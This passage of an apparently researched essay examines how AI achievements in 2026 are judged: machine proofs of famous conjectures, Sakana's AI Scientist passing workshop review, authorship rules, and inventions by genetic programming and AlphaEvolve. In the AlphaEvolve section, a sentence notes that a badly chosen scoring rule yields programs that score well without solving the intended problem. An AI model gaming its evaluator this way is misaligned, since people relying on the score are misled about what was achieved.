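These theorems are not elementary, and their answers were not already known. It is also no longer plausible to complain that they lack interest. When the number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about the Riemann proof in Cambridge, the audience "nearly burst the lecture theatre", according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The successes also extend well beyond one field. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of them and to have solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

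*Mathocalypse* (Stewartson, 2026), a technologist's commentary, still raises the brute-force objection, describing chatbots that "persistently try infinite combinations of existing math constructs" until a sequence of steps checks out. OpenAI did use an enormous amount of computation on Navier–Stokes, with about 10,000 agents working for 88 hours, the equivalent of one agent working nonstop for a century. But the agents could not have tried every combination. A 100-step proof with only ten options at each step would have 10¹⁰⁰ candidates, far more than any computer could examine, so the agents must have been good at choosing which ideas to pursue. The October results were also much cheaper. Leech and colleagues put the average at three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, or very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. That average leaves out the failures, and OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000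 problems to solve 372.

Stewartson's phrase "existing math constructs" implies a separate objection, that the machines only recombine what people have already thought of. The mathematician Roman Sauer gave a better-informed view in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). A favourite trick of his is to replace a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics and use it where nobody would expect it. OpenAI's model used this trick, along with two papers that built on it, to solve two problems that he thinks "could not be farther apart". Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative". He also recalled the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they reuse again and again. If recombining known ideas can't be creative, then much of what mathematicians do isn't creative either.

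Others dismissed the October results because they had no practical use. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, acknowledged knowing of no direct applications. One of the results is a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, but the improvement is so slight that he does not expect anyone to adopt it soon. But he argued that anyone who harps on this does not understand how mathematical progress eventually leads to advances in science and technology. The same objection would also apply to most of the human mathematics that people have admired.

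Tymoczko's complaint that people cannot survey computer proofs has held up best. A person reading one line of the 17-million-line Riemann proof every second, without sleeping, would need more than six months to finish. Lean removes much of the worry about errors because people no longer have to survey every line. They still have to read the theorem's statement and definitions, since Lean cannot check whether someone has translated the Riemann hypothesis into code correctly. But a reader can be certain that the theorem is true without understanding why.

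Some machine proofs are less opaque. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis and keeps the zeros a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Tim Santens, a contributor to Proofs and Prompts, had considered such a result "complete science fiction". Human experts worked through the proof within two weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), and one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

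### Counting the counterexamples

Another way to discount machine mathematics is to say that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A machine can refute a general claim by trying many candidates until it finds one counterexample, but a proof has to cover infinitely many cases at once, which seems to require more insight. Unlike most discounts, this one can be tested, since it implies that AI will refute general claims more often than it proves them.

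In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, then recorded which had been resolved, when, and how. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

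The human figure is probably based on a few dozen results at most, so the gap between a fifth and a quarter could easily be chance. But if AI were mainly good at counterexamples, its share would be far above the human one, and it is not. Leech and colleagues found almost the same proportion in OpenAI's October release, where 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples. The two counts are only partly independent, because many of the well-known problems solved this autumn were in that release.

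Some results are hard to classify. The Navier–Stokes proof describes a flow that blows up, which makes it a counterexample to the claim that smooth flows stay smooth. Yet nobody could have found it by testing flows on a computer, because no simulation can show that a speed becomes infinite. Counting such results as counterexamples would raise the AI share but would barely support the idea that the machines rely on trial and error.

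Frequent mention in papers measures how well known a problem is, not how hard or important it is. One proof can settle several problems, as the local smoothing proof did, so the 32 solved problems may not represent 32 separate discoveries. Djbinder includes problems that people solved with heavy AI assistance, so the count does not show what machines can do alone. It also does not show how often they fail.

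*How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) measured AI's contributions against lists of problems that mathematicians had drawn up in advance, including the Millennium problems and Ben Green's 100 open problems. Such lists prevent hindsight from influencing which problems are chosen, but the report still called the measure crude and concluded that the value of AI's contributions was difficult to quantify. It appeared in August, before the largest results.

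### Understanding as the goal

In August, the day after OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems, Borretti's *Mathematics Without Mathematicians* listed the "sophistry" he expected people to use to explain away AI's success in mathematics, and how events would probably refute each argument. The most prominent objection came a few weeks later from people who fully accepted the success.

On 11 September, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. Famous problems served as landmarks because, when people solved one, the solution was a sure sign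 of new insight. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the argument until a student could learn it from a textbook. Companies that treat the problems as benchmarks rush to announce solutions without isolating the new ideas or properly crediting earlier work. The medallists fear that mass-producing "true/false" statements "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

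The medallists discount the solved problem as a sign of progress in human mathematics. Unlike most people who discounted chess or conversation, they do not say that the machines lack intelligence. They even write of "AI-conceived ideas", though they think these will never become fully alive unless mathematicians develop them. The Riemann proof, which came ten weeks later, illustrates their point well, since it settled the most famous question in mathematics but left people with little idea why the hypothesis is true.

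*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that more than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week. One response came from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argued that what counts as understanding changes. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages and is too much for any one person to fully absorb. Nguyen's employer is one of the companies that the medallists criticise, but the example is a good one because it shows that mathematicians tolerated proofs nobody could survey before language models wrote any.

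Mathematicians praised understanding before machines started proving theorems, so they were not moving the goalposts by continuing to do so afterwards. William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, argued at length for the importance of understanding in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. As Collas (2026) recounts in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Thurston replaced the question of how mathematicians prove theorems with the question of how they advance human understanding. He thought the quarrel over the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about its truth and reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof".

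He also described how proving many theorems can damage a field even when a human does it, which is close to what the medallists fear. As a young man he proved a series of theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, and within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject. He did not believe it was exhausted. His papers had given people results without teaching them how he thought, and newcomers felt that he was solving all the remaining problems. In his later work he put more effort into helping others build on his ideas.

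The profession nevertheless rewards proofs. The Clay Institute attached its $1 million prizes to them, and mathematicians give most of the credit for a theorem to whoever proves it first. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, opens with Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves, but then describes how the incentives work in practice. Bessis once announced what he considers his best theorem on a conference slide and never wrote out the proof. Because he had claimed the result, nobody else had an incentive to write it up. Collas likewise argues that the economics of the field led mathematicians to mistake theorems for its product long before anyone trained a model.

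The medallists are thus defending an ideal that mathematicians have long professed but only partly rewarded. Someone who shared Thurston's view in 1994 can consistently discount a machine's theorem today. But people have changed their standards if they once treated the Riemann hypothesis as the supreme test of mathematical ability and now say that proving it hardly matters.

A machine could in principle meet the medallists' standard too, by explaining its proofs well enough for students to learn from them. Aaronson raises the possibility of leaving the understanding to AI models as well, though he would rather keep it with people. The Riemann proof is still far from ready for a textbook. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable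 travesty of slop".

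## Writing a publishable scientific paper alone

Alexander's first remaining candidate was a machine that writes a publishable scientific paper alone. In addition to any proof, the machine has to choose a question, find out what others have written about it, explain the answer to readers and, in most sciences, run experiments. A paper usually counts as publishable if it passes peer review, in which other researchers in the field read it and recommend accepting or rejecting it. This milestone therefore already had a test and judges who knew the subject.

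### How the AI Scientist works

The AI Scientist, the Sakana system that prompted Alexander's essay, works only on machine learning. Experiments in that field are mostly programs that train neural networks, so the system does not need a laboratory. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. Both use existing language models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the team contributed the instructions and tools that connect them.

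A person starts by naming an area of research. A language model, told to act as an "ambitious AI PhD student", proposes ideas and stores them in an archive, which it uses to develop further ideas. In the 2024 version, the model writes a hypothesis and a test plan for each idea, and scores its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. The system then searches an online index of scientific papers, for up to ten rounds, and discards any idea that is too close to existing work.

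For the 2024 version, people also supplied a working program, which the system modified in up to five experiments run in a fixed order. The newer version writes its own program and explores many variations in a branching tree, as a chess program explores moves. Each point in the tree is one experiment, with its code, results and graphs. If the code crashes, or if a model that can read images finds a graph mislabelled or misleading, the system marks the experiment as faulty. It then extends several branches at once, repairing some faulty experiments and refining some sound ones. A language model judges which experiments to pursue, because there is no formula for scoring them like the one Deep Blue used for chess positions.

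The search has four stages. The system first gets a simple version of the experiment to run, then adjusts its settings until the results are stable on at least two sets of data. Next it carries out the main research plan. Finally, it removes or changes parts of the method to see which matter. After each stage, a language model picks the best experiment, and the next stage starts from it.

In one run that Lu and colleagues describe, the system studied how to stop a network from relying on shortcuts, the same weakness that had inflated scores on the Winograd schemas. It built a set of handwritten digits in which colour was a misleading clue, and tested whether slowing down part of the network's learning would help. In later experiments, it fixed a crash, balanced the combinations of colour and digit, and added photographs of faces and birds.

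A language model writes the paper by filling in a standard conference template, using the system's notes and graphs. It searches for papers to cite and writes a reason for including each one. The image-reading model checks that the captions match the figures.

In the last step, a language model reviews the paper five times under the guidelines of a leading conference, and another combines the reviews into a decision. Lu and colleagues report that this automated reviewer matches human decisions about as well as human reviewers match each other. They measure this with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. The automated reviewer scored 66% on papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. Human reviewers also scored 66% in an earlier experiment in which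 two committees judged the same papers.

The automated reviewer and the human committees scored equally but made very different errors. The automated reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that people had rejected, compared with 17% for the committees. It matched their score because it rarely rejected a paper that people had accepted. Its approval is therefore much weaker evidence of quality than a person's. This matters because Lu and colleagues also used the automated reviewer to show that newer models and more computing produce better papers.

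### From the 2024 papers to the workshop

Alexander reported in his essay for Astral Codex Ten that experts found the first papers trivial and badly reasoned, and that the developers, accused of fabrication, replied that less than ten percent of the output was made up. The developers also said that the system's papers could meet the standard of a leading conference, but only an earlier automated reviewer had judged them, and by Alexander's reading it had accepted about one paper in eighty. According to DW, the system could produce a paper for as little as $15, and an independent team that tested it compared the result to the work of "an unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline".

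In 2025 the developers sent three papers by the newer version to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, for human reviewers to judge. Workshops are smaller meetings held alongside a conference, and they accept more preliminary work. This one, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", was for disappointing results that revealed the limits of current methods. The conference and workshop organisers agreed to the experiment, and a university ethics board approved it. Reviewers knew that a few of the 43 submissions came from a machine, but not which ones.

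One of the three papers received scores of 6 ("weak accept"), 7 ("accept") and 6. Its average of 6.33 put it in the top 45% of submissions. The paper tested a training method intended to help networks combine familiar elements in new ways, and reported that it did not work. The other two papers scored too low for acceptance. The team withdrew all three, as it had promised to do whatever the result.

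Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the workshop's bar was low. It accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. If every submission had a 70% chance, someone who sent in three would get at least one accepted 97% of the time. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made the same point in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*. She asked whether "a mediocre graduate student" could get one paper in three accepted at such a workshop, and answered "Sure!" Her comparison is dismissive, but two years earlier few people would have compared a machine to a graduate student at all.

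The workshop never accepted the paper, though the organisers told the team that they would very probably have done so. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) explains that the organisers skipped their own final review, at which they could in theory have rejected the paper, because they knew it would be withdrawn.

The team reviewed the three papers itself and judged none good enough for the main conference. Lu and colleagues list the system's usual faults: naive ideas, code that does not do what the paper describes, repeated figures and inaccurate citations. In one case the system credited a well-known type of neural network to a 2016 work instead of the 1997 paper that introduced it.

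People filtered the system's output at every stage and then chose which papers to submit, and this is the hardest qualification to weigh. Lu and colleagues reply that without the filtering the system would have written the same three papers, along with others, at greater total cost. That is true, but someone would still have had to pick out those three, just as someone has to find the good pictures among thousands that a camera takes at random. Deciding which results are worth showing to others is part of a scientist's job.

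How much the selection helped depends on the team's criteria. In *Nature*, Lu and colleagues say they chose papers by whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code ran and worked as intended, and whether the formatting was correct. A year earlier, Sakana AI said the team submitted the papers it thought were "the top 3", considering quality and variety. If the team selected for quality, it did some of the reviewers' work in advance, so one success in three overstates how often the system writes a paper of this standard.

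The machine's clearest advantage was cost. Jeff Clune, one of the project's leaders, told Scientific American that the system produced a passable paper within 15 hours for about $140. Schneider thought a graduate student might need a semester to write a first accepted workshop paper. Even if the team had thrown away twenty papers for each one it submitted, each submission would have cost less than $3,000.

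### What *Nature* published

On 25 March 2026, *Nature* published an article by eight people describing the AI Scientist and the experiments they ran with it. Some press reports gave the impression that the journal had published a paper written by an AI, but the paper the AI Scientist wrote is in the supplementary material, as an example.

*Nature* may have contributed to the confusion. Its editorial, which The Point reposted, described the journal as publishing a paper with an "unusually underwhelming finding at its heart", that a technique had failed to improve how neural networks learn. That was the finding of the machine's paper. The editorial then explained that the editors cared about how the work had been done. The Brighter Side's *The AI Scientist takes a big step toward end-to-end automation* opened with "A paper built entirely by artificial intelligence" and later described "the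 study" as having a flat result, which makes it hard to tell that there were two papers.

The human authors' article had a cool reception too. Maria Liakata, who studies language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Scientific American that the approach was "without any real novelty". Clune himself called the machine's papers "okay but not great". He found some ideas truly creative, but thought the logic and writing did not fit together well. These critics did not have to change their standards to be unimpressed, because acceptance by a workshop that takes 70% of submissions had never been considered a test of intelligence.

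### The meaning of "alone"

Other groups have reported similar or better results, with different amounts of human help. Intology announced that its system Zochi had passed peer review for the main proceedings of the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a far more selective venue than a workshop. The Autoscience Institute said that ICLR workshops had accepted its system's papers before the AI Scientist's. Sakana AI points out that a rival, almost certainly Autoscience, submitted its papers to a track for very short papers, which accepted them even though reviewers on average recommended rejection.

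The largest set of machine-written papers comes from Google. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave their system 107 research problems from recent papers at leading venues. It improved on the best human result for 86 of them and wrote a paper about each success. The average improvement was 25%.

| System | What people did | Who judged the papers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2025) | Named the topic, filtered the output at each stage, picked three papers | Workshop reviewers |
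| Autoscience's system (2025) | Wrote the section on related work, polished the language, edited citations and formatting | Reviewers and organisers of a short-paper track |
| Zochi (2025) | Checked the results before submission, corresponded with the reviewers | Reviewers for a main conference |
| ScientistTwo (2026) | Supplied the problem | Two AI reviewers |

None of these systems worked entirely alone, and people disagree about which kinds of help matter. In July 2026 Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026), a post that AI agents drafted and people edited, stated that no AI-generated paper had yet met the standard of a main conference. This can be true only if the help Zochi received disqualifies it. But a rule that strict might also disqualify the AI Scientist, because people had selected its papers. The institute, where Clune is a faculty member, could answer that nobody changed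 a word of those papers, whereas Intology's staff had dealt with Zochi's reviewers. But selecting papers and dealing with reviewers probably both improved the chances of acceptance.

Human scientists rarely work alone either. A doctoral student whose supervisor suggested the topic and chose which draft to submit would normally still count as the author. It may be more useful to ask who did what at each step. *Autonomous scientific discovery* (Guo, Di and colleagues, 2026) does this by rating a system's autonomy separately for each stage of research.

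ScientistTwo did almost everything except choose the problem. That is a large exception, because someone had already decided that the question was worth asking and how to measure an answer, and had published a solution to improve on. Still, the improvements are good evidence of skill. Nam and colleagues reran the code to confirm the reported numbers. They also checked all 1,814 references and found no invented ones, which had been a recurring problem with the AI Scientist. Their claim that the papers are as good as accepted human ones is less well supported. AI reviewers rated the papers above the average paper accepted at two leading conferences, but these reviewers may be as lenient as the one that Lu and colleagues built.

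Papers in theoretical computer science need proofs instead of experiments, and machines became good at proofs this year. In August, Feige (2026) wrote in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that works of major-conference quality "done almost entirely by AI tools" were becoming more frequent. The theorems that machines proved in the autumn were well above that standard, though people had posed those problems too.

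Progress outside mathematics and computing is harder to find. *Large language models (LLMs) demonstrated the ability to generate accurate research manuscripts* (Xi, 2026) summarises a platform by Ifargan and colleagues that guides language models from a research dataset to a complete paper. The platform was reliable for simple tasks, but people had to intervene more as the data became more complex. Here "alone" covers only the analysis and writing, since the platform starts with data that somebody else has collected.

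A cleaner test may never take place. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference does not allow purely AI-written papers. A group trying to show that its system could pass review there would have to break the rules or have a person share the work. Sui also said that conferences usually lack reliable ways to detect machine-written work, so a machine-written paper may already have been accepted without anyone announcing it.

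### Who may sign a paper

The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* turned down the Logic Theorist's proof because it objected to the theorem, not to the program as a co-author. Many venues now reject any machine as an author, however good the result. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, bars AI systems from the author list and requires every paper to include a statement about AI use, even if no AI was used.

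The usual argument against counting AI research agents as authors is that nobody can hold them morally responsible for what they contribute. Pennock (2026) makes this argument in the review *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*. Pennock also rejects the word "scientist" for these agents, which would rule out the name of Sakana's system, The AI Scientist. An author gets credit for a paper and answers for its mistakes. The argument concerns only the second role, so someone can accept it and still think that a machine had every idea in the paper.

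Mathematicians took a similar position in June 2026, before the largest AI results. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, lists values of the field. One is that results are attributable to "specific authors who take credit for their discovery" and who answer for their correctness. The declaration also warns that models often fail to cite the human work they draw on. According to The Next Web, it asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, to remain personally responsible for their results and not to credit AI systems as authors.

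The companies have not followed this advice. Quanta Magazine reported in November that Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author, while OpenAI signs papers as a company. Pennock's argument applies to Claude but less easily to OpenAI, because people can hold a company responsible, and even sue it. The Declaration's wording covers both cases, since a company's name does not identify a specific person who found the proof and can explain it. But if a model did most of the work, listing only humans would mislead readers about where the ideas came from. Fully disclosing the model's role in the paper could solve that problem without making the model an author.

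### The falling value of a publication

Universities and funders have long used papers to judge the people who write them. This works only if a paper is harder for a weak researcher to produce than for a strong one. Suppose 80% of strong job candidates could have written a certain paper, but only 20% of weak ones. Seeing the paper then multiplies the odds that a candidate is strong by four. If AI raises those figures to 95% and 80%, the same paper multiplies the odds by only about 1.2, even though it is just as good as before.

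Something like this seems to be happening. Lemire (2026), in *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine*, claims that someone who is not a high-level mathematician can now use AI to produce, in a few weeks, the equivalent of a good doctoral thesis in mathematics. Lemire is a software researcher, and this is an opinion rather than a measurement. In biology, Turner (2026), in *What Counts as Impact?*, quotes an essay by Ran Blekhman saying that the scientific paper "has come loose from the science". Blekhman's complaint is harsher than Lemire's because he was thinking of plausible papers with no research behind them.

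The number of submissions has also risen sharply. *Explaining the New Policies*, published by the organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, reports that ICLR received 12,000 papers for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. STOC had received about 800 in each of the previous two years, and the organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. Even with the new rules, STOC's public list has 1,665 papers. These totals do not show how many papers a machine wrote.

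The STOC organisers worry that AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding them, their field or why they matter. Under the new rules, nobody may be an author on more than five submissions, every author must be human, and the papers and their authors' names are public. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author appears on screen and explains the work.

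The video is the biggest change to the standard. The organisers first said the paper would remain the main thing under review, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper because of a poor talk, "with no consideration of the technical merits of the paper". A correct and important proof may therefore no longer get a fair reading unless a person can explain it. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) welcomes the video as a check that at least one author understands the paper, and as an obstacle to people who generate papers from a few prompts. It also warns that the video could hurt authors who are not native speakers of English.

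ICLR chose simpler limits for 2027, allowing 20 papers per author but only one for anyone who has never published at a major conference in the field.

A group of researchers in theoretical computer science has proposed that hiring committees consider no more than three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any number of earlier ones, and test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them, for instance with a talk at the blackboard. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) recommends the proposal but asks why it took AI to make the field put quality before quantity.

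Parts of Europe were already judging researchers on only a few papers. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, writes that every hiring committee she has served on asked candidates for three papers, and that German and Dutch research funders also consider only a few. Counting papers was a poor way to judge people even before machines could write papers, so it is hard to attribute the whole change to AI. However, the cut-off date of July 2026 makes sense only as a response to AI.

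Papers are being discounted for a different reason than chess was. People thought less of chess as a test because Deep Blue had won without seeming intelligent. Conferences and committees now think less of a paper as evidence about its human author because they take for granted that a machine could have done much of the work. The new rules also mainly exclude machines from the test rather than making it harder for them, since a program cannot be an author or appear in the video as one.

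### Alexander's forecast

Alexander had expected one of the system's papers to "sneak over" a journal's threshold in a few years, without convincing anybody of anything. A paper by the system scored above a human threshold sooner than that, about half a year after his essay. But the venue was a workshop rather than a journal, and the team withdrew the paper, so this part of the forecast has not literally come true. Zochi's paper comes closer, because computer scientists treat their main conferences much as other fields treat journals, but Zochi is a different system and had human help. "Sneak over" fits the workshop paper well, but not the machine proofs of 2026, which no serious journal could call marginal.

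The prediction about people was right for the workshop paper. Outsiders called it mediocre, and even Clune did not argue that it showed the AI Scientist was intelligent. But if "anything" includes beliefs about what machines can do, the prediction had failed by the autumn of 2026. The STOC organisers asked authors to explain their papers on camera, so they must have been convinced that a machine could write a good paper for someone who did not understand it.

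## Inventing a new technology

Alexander's second remaining candidate was a machine that invents a new technology. He expected that an AI trained on past technologies would generate and filter designs until it found a slightly better jet engine, and that everyone would call the result meaningless. Engineers can build a design and measure how well it works, so this milestone depends less on reviewers' opinions than a scientific paper does. Computers had been inventing by generating and filtering designs since the 1990s, though the early systems learned nothing from past technologies.

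### Koza's evolved circuits

Stanford computer scientist John Koza championed genetic programming, a method that breeds programs much as a farmer breeds animals. MIT Technology Review's *Origin of the Patents* (2001) reported that he hoped the method would eventually lead to automated "invention machines".

To design a circuit, Koza's team first specified what it should do. A low-pass filter, for example, should let low frequencies through and block high ones. The computer created a population of random programs. Each program gave instructions for growing a circuit from a simple starting circuit, often a single wire, by adding components or splitting connections. A simulator predicted how each circuit would behave, and the computer scored it against the specification. To make the next generation, the computer copied some of the better programs, changed others at random and swapped parts between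 pairs. It repeated this cycle until a circuit met the specification.

Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, explains how a genetic programming search for a circuit gets started. A random circuit with many components almost never works, because every component needs the right position and value. But a single capacitor connected to ground filters a signal a little, which gives later generations something to build on. In one run, that single capacitor was the best circuit in the first generation, and the search ended with a seven-rung ladder that infringed a 1917 patent.

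Koza called a machine's result "human-competitive" if it met any one of eight criteria:

- It matches or improves on a patented invention, or would itself qualify for a patent today.
- It is at least as good as a result that a peer-reviewed journal once accepted as new.
- It is at least as good as a result in an archive kept by an internationally recognised panel of experts.
- It is publishable in its own right as a new scientific result, regardless of how it was produced.
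- It is at least as good as the latest human solution to a long-standing problem that people have solved better and better.
- It is at least as good as a result that experts considered an achievement when it was first discovered.
- It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty.
- It wins or holds its own in a regulated competition against people or programs written by people.

These criteria differ greatly in difficulty. The Logic Theorist's proof would have failed the fourth, because the journal rejected it for lack of novelty. But the 76 results that Koza had listed by 2010 included a football program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs.

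Patents make a better test than most, because an examiner who knew nothing about Koza's project had already judged that the idea was new and not obvious. Genetic programming duplicated or infringed 21 inventions patented in the 20th century and seven from the 21st. Most of the evolved designs did the same job as the patented one in a different way. However, Koza's team knew from each patent that a solution existed, which a real inventor doesn't. Only two of the 76 results were patentable new inventions. Both concerned controllers, devices that keep a machine at, for example, a set speed or temperature.

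### An antenna in orbit

In March 2006 NASA launched three small satellites carrying antennas that a computer had evolved. *Human-competitive evolved antennas* (Lohn, Hornby and Linden, 2008) describes the antennas as the first evolved hardware in space. The mission needed an antenna that worked over a wide angle and range of frequencies. The team used two versions of its software, one that allowed the antenna's arms to branch and one that did not, and made and tested the best design from each.

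NASA's contractor had designed an antenna for the same mission by hand. Lohn and his colleagues called the evolved antennas "comparable in performance" to the contractor's, though in another abstract Hornby, Lohn and Linden wrote that both evolved antennas had outperformed it. The evolutionary method had a clearer advantage when a change of orbit altered the requirements. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* reports that the software needed only minimal changes to evolve a new design.

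Few people mention the antenna or Koza's controllers when they argue about machine intelligence. Even Alexander, in 2024, treated inventing a new technology as a future milestone, although Koza and two colleagues had received a US patent for the controllers in 2005.

One likely reason is that nobody had said beforehand that designing an antenna would be impressive. The satellite antenna was compared with a contractor's design that hardly anyone had heard of, whereas the chess computer played the world champion in a public match. The method also looks unintelligent to anyone who reads how it works. In his essay for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander recalled that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, was similarly dismissed as "just mechanical". Koza found that the method produced more results, and more intricate ones, as computing power increased, so it was easy to credit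 faster computers. These inventions may therefore have gone unnoticed rather than been discounted, since people can only lower their opinion of a feat they once thought important.

### How AlphaEvolve works

In May 2025, Google announced an agent that replaces Koza's random changes with suggestions from language models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) and later papers by its users describe the process:

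1. A person explains the problem, supplies a simple program that attempts it, and usually writes an evaluator, which is another program that scores each attempt.
2. AlphaEvolve selects some of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
3. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code. A fast model supplies a wide range of ideas, and a more powerful one supplies better-considered suggestions.
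4. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
5. AlphaEvolve stores the best ones and starts again from step 2.

The system also keeps some variety among the stored programs, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains. Otherwise the search might spend all its time refining one early success.

People still do a lot of the work in the first step. Google DeepMind reported setting up most of its mathematical experiments within hours, but according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. If a scoring rule rewards the wrong thing, AlphaEvolve will produce programs that score well without solving the intended problem.

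Most of AlphaEvolve's results are small improvements to systems that matter a great deal to Google. It found a rule for assigning jobs to computers that recovers, on average, 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also sped up one calculation used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut the total training time by 1%. It matched the best known solution to about 75% of a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, and improved on it for 20%.

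The open-source system described in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, so the approach does not depend on Google's own software.

### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The ordinary method needs 64, because each of the 16 numbers in the answer is a sum of four products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve made 15 successive changes to a program that searches for multiplication schemes, and the improved program found the one that uses 48.

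Critics objected that people had matched or beaten this number decades ago. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd, who has nothing to do with the pronoun test, published a trick based on this identity:

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

The right-hand side has three multiplications instead of two, but x₁x₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and y₁y₂ only on a column of the second, so a computer can calculate each once and reuse it. For 4 × 4 matrices, the 16 entries need two new products each, making 32. The four rows need eight more in total and the four columns another eight, which brings the count to 48. Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970.

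The reply is that Winograd's identity works only if x₂y₂ equals y₂x₂, which is true of numbers but not generally of matrices. This matters because 4 × 4 schemes are mainly used to multiply much larger matrices, by dividing each into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks and treating the blocks as numbers. Since the blocks are themselves matrices, Winograd's and Waksman's schemes fail, while Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's still work. A computer can divide matrices with 1,024 rows and columns in this way five times. Multiplying them then takes 49⁵ (about 282 million) multiplications with Strassen's scheme and 48⁵ (about 255 million) with AlphaEvolve's, a saving of about 10%, not counting additions.

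An earlier DeepMind system had already found a scheme with 47 multiplications that can be repeated in this way, but it works only in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. A better objection is that AlphaEvolve may not have been first. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, mention in a footnote that someone had announced a similar result before AlphaEvolve. They also transformed AlphaEvolve's scheme, which needed complex numbers, into one that uses only fractions, so they probably didn't consider the machine's result meaningless.

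### A circuit in Google's chips

The strongest candidate for a 2026 invention by an agent is a circuit design that AlphaEvolve proposed. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published in May, the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said the design was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of AI chips. Engineers cannot patch a finished chip as they can software, so using the design is good evidence that they trusted it.

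The evidence is otherwise thin. Google gave no measurements for the circuit, and Dean works for Google, which sells access to AlphaEvolve. The circuit may also be the one Google described a year earlier, when AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a part that engineers had already heavily optimised. If so, it is a useful simplification rather than a new kind of chip.

Google published more numbers for AlphaEvolve's other work. The system improved a program that corrects errors in DNA sequencing, reducing one type of error by 30%, and a director at the sequencing company PacBio vouched for the improvement. The logistics company FM Logistic used it to make its routes 10.4% more efficient, saving more than 15,000 kilometres of travel a year.

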